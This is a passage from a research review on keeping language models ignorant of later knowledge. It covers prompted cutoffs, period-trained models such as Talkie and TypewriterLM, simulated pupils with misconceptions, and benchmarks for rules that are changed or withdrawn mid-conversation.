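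A model can also use the forbidden fact to find the expected answer. If it reasons that the pandemic moved the games to 2021 and that someone in 2018 wouldn't know this, it will correctly choose 2020. This helps when people at the time would have given a definite answer. It doesn't help a model that knows the outcome make a forecast, because nobody can look up what probability a well-informed person should have given to, say, a ceasefire.

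The test of word meanings was also lenient. A program compared each definition with the old and new meanings and counted a success if the cutoff moved the definition even slightly closer to the old meaning relative to the new one.

### Leaks in four other tasks

In *ExAnte*, a benchmark presented at the EACL conference, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) checked what each model knew before counting leaks in its predictions. They first asked for a stock price or the date of an event without a cutoff, and kept only the cases the model got right, because a model can't leak a fact it doesn't know.

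In the stock task, the model had to predict a price one year after the pretended date, and a prediction within 3% of the real price counted as a leak. In the date task, it had to say when an unforeseeable event, such as the wreck of the Costa Concordia, happened. In the other two tasks, it had to list either facts about a topic or notable research papers, using only what was available before the cutoff.

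The table gives the percentage of leaks. The plain prompt only places the model at a date ("Suppose you are at..."), the instruction adds that the model must not use later information, and the self-check has the model review its first answer and redo it if necessary.

| Task | GPT-4o: plain | Instruction | Self-check | Gemini 1.5 Pro: plain | Instruction | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
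| Stock price | 86.6 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 36.2 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Date, cutoff one week before | 67.3 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 20.0 |
| Date, cutoff one year before | 12.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 86.1 | 71.7 | 3.8 |
| Facts on a topic | 12.5 | 10.2 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 14.8 |
| Research papers | 82.0 | 86.1 | 80.9 | 78.4 | 77.3 | 38.5 |

The instruction almost eliminated GPT-4o's leaks on stock prices, but it also raised the average distance between the model's predictions and those of human analysts from $72 to $491. GPT-4o avoided the true price partly by giving implausible numbers, much as a character can avoid leaks by claiming ignorance. Gemini's distance rose only from $78 to $85, so a model can leak less and still give sensible forecasts.

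Liu and colleagues suggest that models confuse dates near the cutoff, which would explain why leaks were more common when the event was a week away. Guessing may also contribute, since a guess of a date soon after the cutoff has a fair chance of being right. The instruction had no effect for research papers. A paper's date is a minor detail compared with its content, and the most famous papers on a subject may have appeared a few months after the cutoff. All the models in the table date from 2024.

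### Recalling the cutoff before answering

A prompted cutoff can work better when the model completes a short step before answering. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested two such steps in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*. In self-recall, the model writes one sentence stating its pretended cutoff. In question-recall, it summarizes relevant facts from before the cutoff in one sentence, with their years. A model using both to answer a question about the Tokyo Olympics might first write that its cutoff is 2018, then that Rio hosted the games in 2016.

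They reused the questions of Gao and colleagues and added a stricter measure for dependent events, which required the model to choose the answer that was correct under the cutoff rather than just change its answer. The table gives the percentage of successes by this measure.

| Model | Cutoff instruction only | With "think step by step" | With self-recall | With self-recall, then question-recall |
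|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0 | 32.6 | 53.2 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | 50.5 | 25.1 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 70.2 |

Telling GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success rate. Asai and colleagues suggest that open-ended reasoning brings up later events related to the question, while the recall steps direct the model to earlier ones. The effect may differ in models trained to reason. Models trained this way did better in tests by Gao and colleagues, and the extra instruction barely affected gpt-oss-120b.

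They also asked whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. Llama-3.3-70B's average success rate rose from 72.0% with the instruction alone to 89.5% with both recall steps. However, the correct answer under a cutoff was always "No", because the test included no events the model should still have acknowledged. Part of the gain could therefore come from a general tendency to answer "No".

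The success rates depend heavily on the set-up. With the same cutoff instruction and the more lenient measure, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14.4% of the dependent events in the earlier study and on 56.7% in this one. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff, which may account for some of the difference. The comparison between prompts within their study is more informative than any single rate. Nobody seems to have tested recall steps on forecasts, where predictions have drawn on later knowledge even when the wording showed no sign of it.

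### Training and checking for a movable cutoff

Further training can also teach a model to respect a cutoff. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) trained two models to choose evidence according to the date in each question. On three prediction tasks, leaks fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Performance improved by 6–13% on tasks where earlier information gave strong clues and held steady where it didn't. Erasing later facts, as researchers have tried for simulated pupils, doesn't suit this problem because the date changes from question to question. For example, a model must ignore the result of the 2016 American election when forecasting from 2015 but needs it when forecasting from 2017.

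*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that checks each claim in a prediction. The model must rewrite any claim that relies on overly recent information, and the final prediction uses only approved claims. Accuracy fell most on tasks where the original model had relied most on later facts, as expected if those facts had inflated its accuracy. Later knowledge may still affect a forecast whose claims are all approved, because the model can choose permitted claims that point to the outcome it learned in training.

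### Models that never saw later text

The surest way to make a model truly ignorant of later events is to train it only on text from before a chosen date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. They trained the 1999 model on about three passes over 7 billion tokens of text published before 2000. They then continued training year by year on another 65 billion tokens, saving a copy after each year's text.

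A model also needs further training to answer questions, and the examples used for this can bring in later knowledge. He and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check every example for the conversational versions (*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, 2025). They kept only those that GPT-4.1 classified with full confidence as text that someone could have written before 2000, about 425,000 in all.

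The models then had to complete lists of American presidents and sentences about major events. On items from before their cutoffs, they got 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events right. They got none of the later items right. The 2014 model, for instance, completed a sentence about the world economy in 2020 with "Spanish flu" instead of COVID. These tests cover only six elections and six events, so they can't rule out subtler leaks of later information.

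Two other models were trained on text that ends much earlier. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. To keep modern language out of its further training, they limited each example answer to words from a passage written before 1913, plus common function words such as "the". Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

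### The cost in ability

Old text is scarce and often badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. They also trained a model on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computing as Talkie. Talkie did worse than this model on average, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference.

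Talkie, which has 13 billion weights, scores 49.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, scores 48.8%, and TypewriterLM scores 36.1%. The test's modern English puts the models trained on older text at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues moved suitable questions into an earlier setting and rewrote them in older prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and GPT-2 XL's fell from 48.2% to 41.2%.

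Models with later cutoffs can learn from more text, but the conversational ChronoGPT models still won only 12.6% to 16.8% of comparisons with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a model of similar size that had seen about 31 times as much text. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) narrowed the gap by training a model with 4 billion weights on a trillion dated tokens. It averaged 58.1% on seven tests of reasoning and comprehension, compared with 48.9% for ChronoGPT and 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size. They conclude that excluding later text lowers performance very little. That is true of everyday physical reasoning, where their model scored 78.9% and Gemma scored 80.0%, but not of easy school science, where the scores were 54.4% and 81.8%.

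Differences in ability between models make it harder to measure how much leaks improve results. In a simulated trading strategy based on news headlines, He and colleagues measured return relative to risk. The strategy scored 0.95 with ChronoGPT and 1.76 with Llama-3.2-3B, which had seen later text. Part of the difference must come from Llama's greater ability, so they conclude that at least 54% of Llama's apparent success (0.95 / 1.76) doesn't depend on leaks. *DatedGPT* (2026), a family of twelve models with yearly cutoffs, allows a closer comparison because its members share a design. On a similar task, models whose training text covered the outcomes had a statistically significant advantage.

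### Misdated text

A model trained on old text stays ignorant of later events only if its documents are dated accurately. When Levine and colleagues asked Talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal, although its cutoff is the end of 1930. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some knowledge of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from modern documents with the wrong date, or from introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books. Modern AI transcription systems also sometimes insert modern facts into the text they transcribe from scans.

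Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to journals and other serials. Their library data sometimes dated a serial by the year it began, so volumes from long after 1913 got through the filter. As a result, the model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

To measure such leaks, they asked several models about 1,744 historical events. A strict score required the correct year and some correct information not given in the question, and a relaxed score required only the added information. The table gives percentages for the conversational versions of the models.

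| Model | Events before the cutoff: strict | Relaxed | Events after the cutoff: strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The low scores on events after the cutoff are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem. TypewriterLM recalls only 6.2% of the events it was supposed to learn, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events as well. Talkie scores zero on the strict measure even though its makers observed it describing the New Deal. A leak can also affect a model's values or word choice without adding facts that it can recall.

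Further training also brings in modern influence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged Talkie's replies during conversational training. An earlier version of Talkie answered in bulleted lists after this process, which careful selection of the original text couldn't have prevented.

### Imitating the past without being ignorant of it

A model may not need true ignorance to sound like someone from the past. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared historical models with prompted modern ones on 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or a history of Indian education by a nationalist physician in 1922, and the model has to answer as that source would.

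The first test compared the probability each model gave the authentic answer with the probability it gave false or anachronistic ones. Talkie did best, preferring the authentic answer in 39.5% of the questions about missing sentences and phrases, against 18.2% for its twin trained on the web, and in 44.0% of the questions about knowledge and inference, against 34.1%. Training on old text had evidently made period language more natural to it.

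The order reversed when the models wrote their own answers. In the table, the first four score columns run from 0 to 100. Date fidelity measures how well the style fits the requested year, and the last column gives the average error in the date a trained classifier assigned to the text. Positive errors mean the text sounded too modern.

| Model | Missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Error in years |
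|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, conversational | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 |

GPT-4o, from 2024, sounded about 79 years too modern, but the newest models matched the requested period more closely than Talkie did. Talkie's training text covers a century, with more from the later decades, and its training doesn't require it to distinguish 1850 from 1920. It also scored poorly for missing text and knowledge, partly because it has trouble following complicated instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 greatly improved its style but lowered its scores for missing text and knowledge.

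Even the best models were recognisable as imitators, scoring about 72 for writing in context on a scale where authentic passages average 90. Underwood and colleagues describe a tendency to caricature, with too many "thees" and "thous" and exaggeratedly pious women. Small phrases can be anachronistic too. An 1888 textbook gives the "real cause" of blood flow, while a modern model writes of its "primary driver", an expression that was rare before 1960. When reasoning models were shown their own weak answer beside an authentic one, they rejected their own as the worse one 71% to 84% of the time.

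The context in the prompt affects what a modern model writes. GPT-5.4's score for writing in context fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers paired the questions with the wrong contexts. This shows that the model can imitate a context, but a good imitation can still be influenced by later knowledge. Only 62 of the 866 questions test whether a model declines to answer something that people at the time couldn't have known, and none compares its answers with those it would give if later events had gone differently. GPT-6 Astra can write a convincing paragraph for 1913 about the prospects for peace in Europe, but its choice of arguments may still depend on its knowledge of the war that began a year later.

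## Simulated learners and what their transcripts show

A simulated pupil has to start ignorant and then learn, whereas a model trained only on old text can stay ignorant for a whole conversation. Trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils, and some students teach one because explaining a subject helps people understand it. The pupil usually starts with a misconception, a systematic error in method, while a simulated patient mainly has to reveal facts at the right moment. The pupil should make this error wherever the method applies, keep making it after a vague or irrelevant correction, and stop once a teacher has explained what is wrong.

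*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) describes a simulated third-grader, Raphael, who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column. He gets 351 for 325 − 74 instead of 251. His knowledge state contains a false procedure, which the model has to carry out on new numbers. For 325 − 30, Raphael should say 315. The correct answer, 295, is a leak because it depends on a method he doesn't have. Limiting the decoder to a learner's vocabulary wouldn't prevent this leak, since Raphael knows both numbers. The model also has to get his other arithmetic right, because he has memorised his addition facts and understands carrying.

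### The competence paradox

In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of asking a broadly capable model to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so its training affects even its deliberate mistakes. It may give an expert's answer with an error added, rather than the answer of someone with a consistent misconception. Outside the misconception, a simulated pupil should perform at its assumed level, without expert shortcuts or random mistakes.

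They ask developers to publish an Epistemic State Specification for each simulated pupil. It describes what the pupil can draw on at a given moment, what causes its errors, and how its state changes, if at all. For a system with an explicit record, this amounts to describing Kₜ and its update rule. The specification has five levels:

- **E0, unspecified.** The developer sets no limits on what the pupil knows. A prompt that says only "act like a weak maths student" would be at this level.
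- **E1, static bounded.** The pupil has a fixed set of skills or errors. In GPTeach, which lets new teaching assistants practise, each student has a set problem, such as confusing two ways of repeating steps in a program.
- **E2, curriculum-indexed.** A measure of progress determines what the pupil knows. Agent4Edu, which generates data for adaptive tests, tracks each learner's proficiency and makes recall fade over time.
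- **E3, misconception-structured.** Explicit misconceptions cause the errors. MATHVC, a virtual maths classroom, gives each pupil an altered copy of the problem, and a controller blocks or regenerates any line that mentions a variable missing from that copy.
- **E4, calibrated or learned.** Developers fit the pupil's state and the way it changes to records of real learners. An example would be a pupil whose rate of learning comes from classroom data.

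Yuan and colleagues describe existing systems only for E1 to E3, so the examples for E0 and E4 are hypothetical.

A reporting card sets out the requirements for each level. For E1, the developer must list what the pupil doesn't know and identify the part of the system that enforces those limits. E2 adds a named state variable and a rule for updating it. E3 requires evidence that a misconception produces similar errors on equivalent problems, and E4 requires a test of how well the system predicts real learners' answers. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

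By that rule, at least one of the paper's classifications looks doubtful. The paper places Generative Students at E3. This system answers multiple-choice questions using a list of concepts the student has mastered, doesn't know, or confuses with each other. The paper describes no rule for updating the list, although E2 already requires one.

The paper proposes a standard but does not test it, as its limitations section acknowledges. Nobody yet knows whether simulated pupils with a complete specification leak less than those without one.

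### Errors in conversations with teachers

Xu and colleagues studied simulated pupils whose prompts set out in detail what they had mastered and which misconceptions they had to keep. Besides Raphael, the pupils were Cecilia and Caleb. Cecilia is a first-grader who adds only by drawing circles and counting on from the first number. Caleb is a fifth-grader trying to identify a mystery powder, and he thinks he must check all five of its properties even when fewer would be enough. GPT-4o played Cecilia, and GPT-5.3-chat played Raphael and Caleb.

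The data are 130 transcripts of conversations with human teachers, containing 3,339 pupil utterances. Annotators had marked 488 violations of the pupils' profiles, about one for every seven utterances. Xu and colleagues chose transcripts that each contained at least one violation, so the data can show what kinds of violation occurred but not how often they normally occur.

The table gives the percentage of each pupil's violations that involved too much competence.

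| Type | Example from Raphael | Cecilia | Raphael | Caleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge the pupil shouldn't have | He answers 295 for 325 − 30. | 36.5 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| Awareness of an error, or learning, that the profile rules out | He says he went wrong by subtracting the smaller digit each time. | 7.7 | 12.4 | 10.7 |

The remaining violations either showed too little competence or fitted no category. For example, Raphael once said "I don't know" when asked to take 70 from 120, although his method gives 150. Xu and colleagues conclude that too much competence was the main type of violation for all three pupils. Their figures support this for Raphael and Caleb, but for Cecilia the two types add up to only 44%. Cecilia's simulation used a different task and an older model, so it is unclear which made the difference.

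Raphael's profile also says that he never learns to borrow. If a teacher tells him what to do, he follows the directions but goes back to his own method on the next problem. The exercise is meant to train teachers to find out how a pupil thinks, so these transcripts test whether a model can keep a misconception but not whether it can give one up at the right time.

### Replaying the teacher's questions

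Xu and colleagues then tested whether the same situations would cause violations again. They took cases in which Raphael or Caleb had shown too much competence and put the teacher's last question to five model configurations. The prompt always included the pupil's profile, but the researchers handled the earlier conversation in four ways:

- **Single question.** The model receives only the teacher's last question. If the question makes no sense on its own, GPT-5 rewrites it with as few changes as possible.
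- **Conversation in the system prompt.** The model receives the earlier conversation as text in its opening instructions.
- **Original flow.** The program replays the conversation as a series of messages, with the pupil's old lines presented as the model's own.
- **Regenerated conversation.** The model answers all the earlier questions itself, and GPT-5 adjusts the teacher's lines where they no longer fit.

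The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original violations, broke the profile again.

| Protocol | Raphael (%) | Caleb (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | 61.7 | 21.6 |
| Conversation in the system prompt | 90.0 | 47.1 |
| Original flow | 88.3 | 37.3 |
| Regenerated conversation | 70.0 | 33.3 |

Single questions also produced the lowest violation rates in four of the five configurations, so testing a pupil only with them would probably underestimate its violations.

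It is less clear how much of the increase comes from conversation itself. Every case came from a conversation in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed. Replaying that conversation restores the conditions of the failure, most of which are missing from a single question. The replayed text may also contain earlier violations for the model to imitate. When GPT-5.3-chat generated the pupil's side from scratch, its rate for Raphael was only 8 percentage points above the single-question rate.

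The numbers are also imprecise. The percentages are consistent with just 20 cases for Raphael and 17 for Caleb, each run three times. Four language models judged the replies, and at least three agreed in 86% of evaluations. When people reviewed about 200 of these replies, they accepted the majority verdict on only 81%.

The other configurations were GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5.5 with either no reasoning or high reasoning effort. More capable models generally broke the profile less often, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. With high effort, GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly less often on single questions but more often in conversations. In Zhang's experiments, high effort nearly eliminated leaks in Claude Sonnet 5.5, but those characters only had to ignore a remark. A simulated pupil has to answer a problem wrongly, and reasoning about the problem may lead the model to the right answer.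 Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Good teaching or any correction

A simulated student that is supposed to learn needs a different test, one that compares how it responds to good and poor teaching. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) have a model play a student who has given a wrong answer, then give it one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addresses the misconception behind the answer. Misaligned feedback addresses a different but plausible misconception about the same topic. Generic feedback is always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

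A student with a real misconception should mostly correct the answer only after targeted feedback. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the rates of switching to the right answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score is

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G).

A student who always switches after targeted feedback and never otherwise scores 1, while one who switches equally often after all three kinds of feedback scores 0. The table shows results for four of the seven models on arithmetic problems.

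| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14, even on a second set of problems or when prompted to consider whether the feedback applied to its own approach. The simulated students abandoned their answers after almost any correction.

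The right answers evidently came from the model's training knowledge. In one example, Qwen3-80B-Thinking played a student who had answered x = 13 to the equation |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution. The misaligned feedback was about which terms the absolute value bars enclose, but the student replied that an absolute value can never be negative. The teacher hadn't raised this correct objection. The model presented the solution as something the student had just remembered.

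Having the student explain the wrong answer before the feedback didn't help. Several of the stronger models gave explanations that fit the misconception well, then abandoned the misconception when the teacher corrected them. Models in Zhang's scenes could also describe a limit correctly without keeping to it.

However, the prompt contained the student's wrong answer but not the misconception, so the model had to guess how the student had reasoned. The results show that a wrong answer and an instruction to act like a student aren't enough, but a model might do better with an explicit description like Raphael's. The test also didn't compare the model with real pupils, who sometimes find their own mistake when a teacher asks them to try again, so the ideal score of 1 is an assumption about how pupils should behave.

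To train simulated students, Do and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write about 13,000 replies in which the student accepts feedback when it is targeted and otherwise keeps the old answer, objects, or seems confused. Fine-tuning on these replies raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and 0.250 on a set of real multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.447 and 0.090. Models trained on one set also improved on the other.

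Reinforcement learning brought further gains in most settings. The model earned 1 point for correcting its answer after targeted feedback and lost 1 for failing to. After the other two kinds of feedback, it lost half a point for correcting its answer and earned half a point for not correcting it. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is two thirds of the SFS, so training directly rewards a higher SFS.

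### Places to store a pupil's knowledge

This training makes a model more resistant to irrelevant feedback but, unlike three other designs, doesn't set what a particular pupil knows. In *Teach AI How to Code*, Jin, Lee and colleagues (2023) built a chatbot called AlgoBo with a written record of its knowledge. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) trained a model to lose some of its knowledge and then taught it again. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 60 real learners.

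| Design | Where the pupil's knowledge is | How it changes with teaching | What a new pupil requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoBo | In a text record | The model edits the record. | A new record |
| Unlearning and relearning | In the weights | Further training changes the weights. | Questions to forget and a training run |
| StudentSim | In a small set of added weights for each learner | The weights stay fixed, and the teaching affects only the reply. | That learner's past answers and a training run |

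### AlgoBo's written record

AlgoBo plays a high-school student whom beginners teach about algorithms such as binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. Jin and colleagues first tried an ordinary prompt with GPT-4, but two thirds of their 15 testers found the student awkwardly competent, and one said AlgoBo was "so much smarter than me".

They then added a JSON record with one list of facts and one of code snippets. At each turn, GPT-4 extracts new information from the last three messages and updates the record. It then retrieves the relevant entries and writes a reply using only those. If it finds none, AlgoBo says it isn't sure and asks for an explanation.

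The researchers tested four versions of the record with 27 multiple-choice questions on three algorithms. Nine of the questions involved filling in missing code.

| Record | All questions right (of 27) | Code questions right (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Facts only | 5 | 0 |
| Facts and wrong code | 17 | 5 |
| Facts and correct code | 18 | 7 |

The empty record worked perfectly, but with wrong code in the record, AlgoBo still answered five of the nine code questions correctly, including all three on binary search. Faulty code can contain useful hints, but GPT-4 may also have corrected the code using knowledge from its training. A written record seems to work better for simulating ignorance than for simulating a misconception.

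In a second test, AlgoBo started with the facts-only record and got 8 questions right. It had got 5 right with the same record in the first test, so small differences may be due to chance. Unrelated conversation left the score at 8, correct teaching raised it to 26, and false teaching raised it to 14.

AlgoBo also accepted true statements more readily than false ones. A correct explanation of binary search's running time replaced an earlier false one in the record, but false teaching after correct teaching didn't lower the total score. Jin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 is biased towards widely known facts. If so, training knowledge affects the record as well as the replies, and a simulated pupil may reject false teaching it is supposed to accept. Even when the record is updated correctly, the replies may not reflect the change, since models can keep following rules that a conversation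 has withdrawn.

AlgoBo needs no training, and any number of pupils can share one model. Jin and colleagues wrote 19 worked examples for the prompts, about 290 lines in all. Each reply took about 30 seconds with the GPT-4 of the time. The researchers found it hard to write a record that would make AlgoBo pass or fail a particular problem.

### Unlearning and relearning

Machine unlearning is further training that removes selected knowledge from a model. Song and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B using 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python. They selected 16 common concepts and trained the model on up to 903 questions about them, with plausible wrong answers in place of the right ones. Another 441 questions helped preserve the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. They then tested the model on 730 other questions about the same concepts.

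The original model got about 85% of the test questions right. Accuracy fell to about 75% when the researchers used 10% of the questions about the chosen concepts for unlearning, and to below 50% when they used 40% or more.

The researchers then tried to restore the pupil model's knowledge, either by training it on the original answers or by having a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, coach it by explaining its mistakes. In the coaching method, after each failed attempt, the program trained the pupil on the conversation and let it try the question again. Both methods recovered only part of the lost accuracy, and the shortfall grew with the amount of unlearning. Coaching gave steadier gains, especially after moderate unlearning.

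In one case, the pupil first said that a Python command for linking two error messages was a security measure that hid the original error. After coaching, it chose the right answer and explained that the link helps programmers find the cause. A teacher would want to see this kind of change, but the experiment didn't test whether irrelevant coaching would also have produced it.

Lower accuracy doesn't prove that the model lost the knowledge. Song and colleagues trained it towards wrong answers, so it may have learned to choose them while keeping some of what it knew. DeepSeek, which had full knowledge of Python, also rewrote the pupil's replies to improve their grammar and tone, and could have improved their content too. The abstract claims that the unlearned pupils were more like novices than the prompted ones were, but the paper reports no such comparison and leaves it to future work.

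The method also takes more computation than keeping a record. The unlearning run went through its training data 20 times, and every failed attempt during coaching required another weight update. Song and colleagues reduced the computation by training only a small set of added weights.

### Training on real learners' records

AlgoBo and the unlearned model both reflect a researcher's idea of a beginner. Yang and colleagues instead used the records of 30 real chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. Few people leave enough records to train a model from scratch, so StudentSim first trains Qwen3-4B on the pooled records of 100 to 200 learners in a subject, then trains a small set of added weights on each individual's records.

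Fidelity measures how closely the simulator matches the learner's later behaviour, such as the next chess move, the errors in an essay or the option chosen in a maths question. Responsiveness measures how often the simulator reaches the correct answer after a tutor guides it. The table gives both scores out of 100, including those for GPT-5.4 when prompted to play the same learners.

| Subject | Training records per learner | Fidelity: GPT-5.4 | StudentSim | Responsiveness: GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
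|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1,000 | 23.2 | 51.5 | 71.9 | 90.7 |
| English writing | 73 | 51.4 | 56.2 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Maths | 153 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 71.0 | 91.8 |

StudentSim has a large lead in chess fidelity partly because GPT-5.4 predicts chess moves badly. Maia2, a program that predicts human moves from a player's rating, scored 45.4, only about 6 points below StudentSim. StudentSim's gains in fidelity were also small in writing and maths, where each learner had far fewer records.

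A simulator can score high on responsiveness without being a realistic pupil, because the score rises when it reaches the right answer, whatever the real learner would have done. In the test by Do and colleagues, an untrained Qwen3-4B corrected itself after 94% of targeted feedback on arithmetic problems and after 93% of misaligned feedback. StudentSim's score of 91.8 in maths could also include corrections it would have made whatever the feedback, since Yang and colleagues didn't include irrelevant or generic feedback for comparison.

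Yang and colleagues also trained a chess tutor using a simulator that was itself trained on the pooled chess records. Competitive players judged 90.5% of this tutor's replies to be free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6% when GPT-5.4 played the student during training and 75.7% without this stage of training. The first tutor was also rewarded for describing the board correctly and for its teaching style, so the difference can't all be credited to a more realistic student.

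StudentSim runs on a small model that a school could host itself, but it needs records from each learner. Its use of real data resembles E4, but it wouldn't meet the requirements on Yuan and colleagues' card because it has no list of what the learner doesn't know and no explicit rule for updating one. A developer who wanted a pupil with Raphael's misconception would need records from a child who subtracts as he does. Even then, the developer would have no Kₜ to check the simulator's replies against for leaks.

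## Experiments on rules that change during a conversation

When a teacher corrects a simulated pupil's mistake, the pupil's record and later replies both have to change. Researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a user gives a model an instruction and later changes or withdraws it. These studies are relevant to knowledge states because both tasks need a record that the conversation can revise and a model that follows the current version. This connection is an inference, since none of the experiments specified what a speaker did or did not know.

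The comparison also fits some facts better than others. When Mara tells Ilan at turn 4 that the key is in the tin, his belief about the drawer becomes outdated, much like an instruction that a user has withdrawn. The tin at turn 3 is not like a withdrawn instruction, because Ilan has never known about it.

### Active and withdrawn rules

Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, define the state after turn t as Sₜ = (Aₜ, Rₜ), where Aₜ is the set of active rules and Rₜ is the set of withdrawn ones. Each rule has a type and a setting, such as a maximum of 80 words, and a program can check whether a reply obeys it. Three operations change the state:

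- **Add** puts a rule into Aₜ. If the rule was in Rₜ, adding it again revives it.
- **Amend** puts a new version of a rule into Aₜ and moves the old version to Rₜ.
- **Revoke** moves a rule from Aₜ to Rₜ.

The conversations follow scripts, so a program can work out the correct state at every turn from the list of operations. It then scores each reply on persistence, the share of active rules that the reply obeys, and relapse, the share of withdrawn rules that it still obeys. Here is an invented example with four turns.

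| Turn | Request | Active rules | Withdrawn rules | Reply | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe Lisbon in three bullet points and end with "Any questions?" | Three bullets; end with "Any questions?" | None | Three bullets, then "Any questions?" | 2/2 | – |
| 2 | Now Porto, but end with "Safe travels!" instead. | Three bullets; end with "Safe travels!" | End with "Any questions?" | Three bullets, then "Safe travels!" | 2/2 | 0/1 |
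| 3 | Now Faro. You can drop the bullets. | End with "Safe travels!" | End with "Any questions?"; three bullets | Three bullets, then "Safe travels!" | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | Now Braga, without any commas. | End with "Safe travels!"; no commas | End with "Any questions?"; three bullets | A paragraph with commas, then "Safe travels!" | 1/2 | 0/2 |

Average persistence is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4, or about 0.88. Average relapse over the three turns with a withdrawn rule is (0 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or about 0.17. A conversation counts as a success only if every reply obeys all the active rules and none of the withdrawn ones, so this one fails.

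A reply can also obey a withdrawn rule by chance. If a user bans a word and later allows it again, a reply without that word is weak evidence that the model is still following the ban, because about 95% of ordinary replies wouldn't contain the word anyway. Varshney and Yadav therefore count relapse only for types of rule that at most 10% of ordinary replies obey. They also leave out an old rule if obeying the new version means obeying the old one too. For example, any reply within a new limit of 50 words is also within the old limit of 80.

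### Asking the model to write its own record

Varshney and Yadav first tested Llama-3.1-8B without any additional training, on 240 conversations of four to eight turns. When it answered normally, its persistence was 0.793 and relapse 0.109. Persistence fell steadily from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth, while relapse stayed about the same.

They then told the model to begin each reply with a JSON record of the active and withdrawn rules. A program removed this record before scoring the rest of the reply. Persistence fell to 0.587, relapse rose to 0.162, and the share of successful conversations fell from 27.5% to 8.8%. The record was right only 0.3% of the time. The model omitted rules, confused one type of rule with another, invented rules from the subject of the task, and always left the list of withdrawn rules empty.

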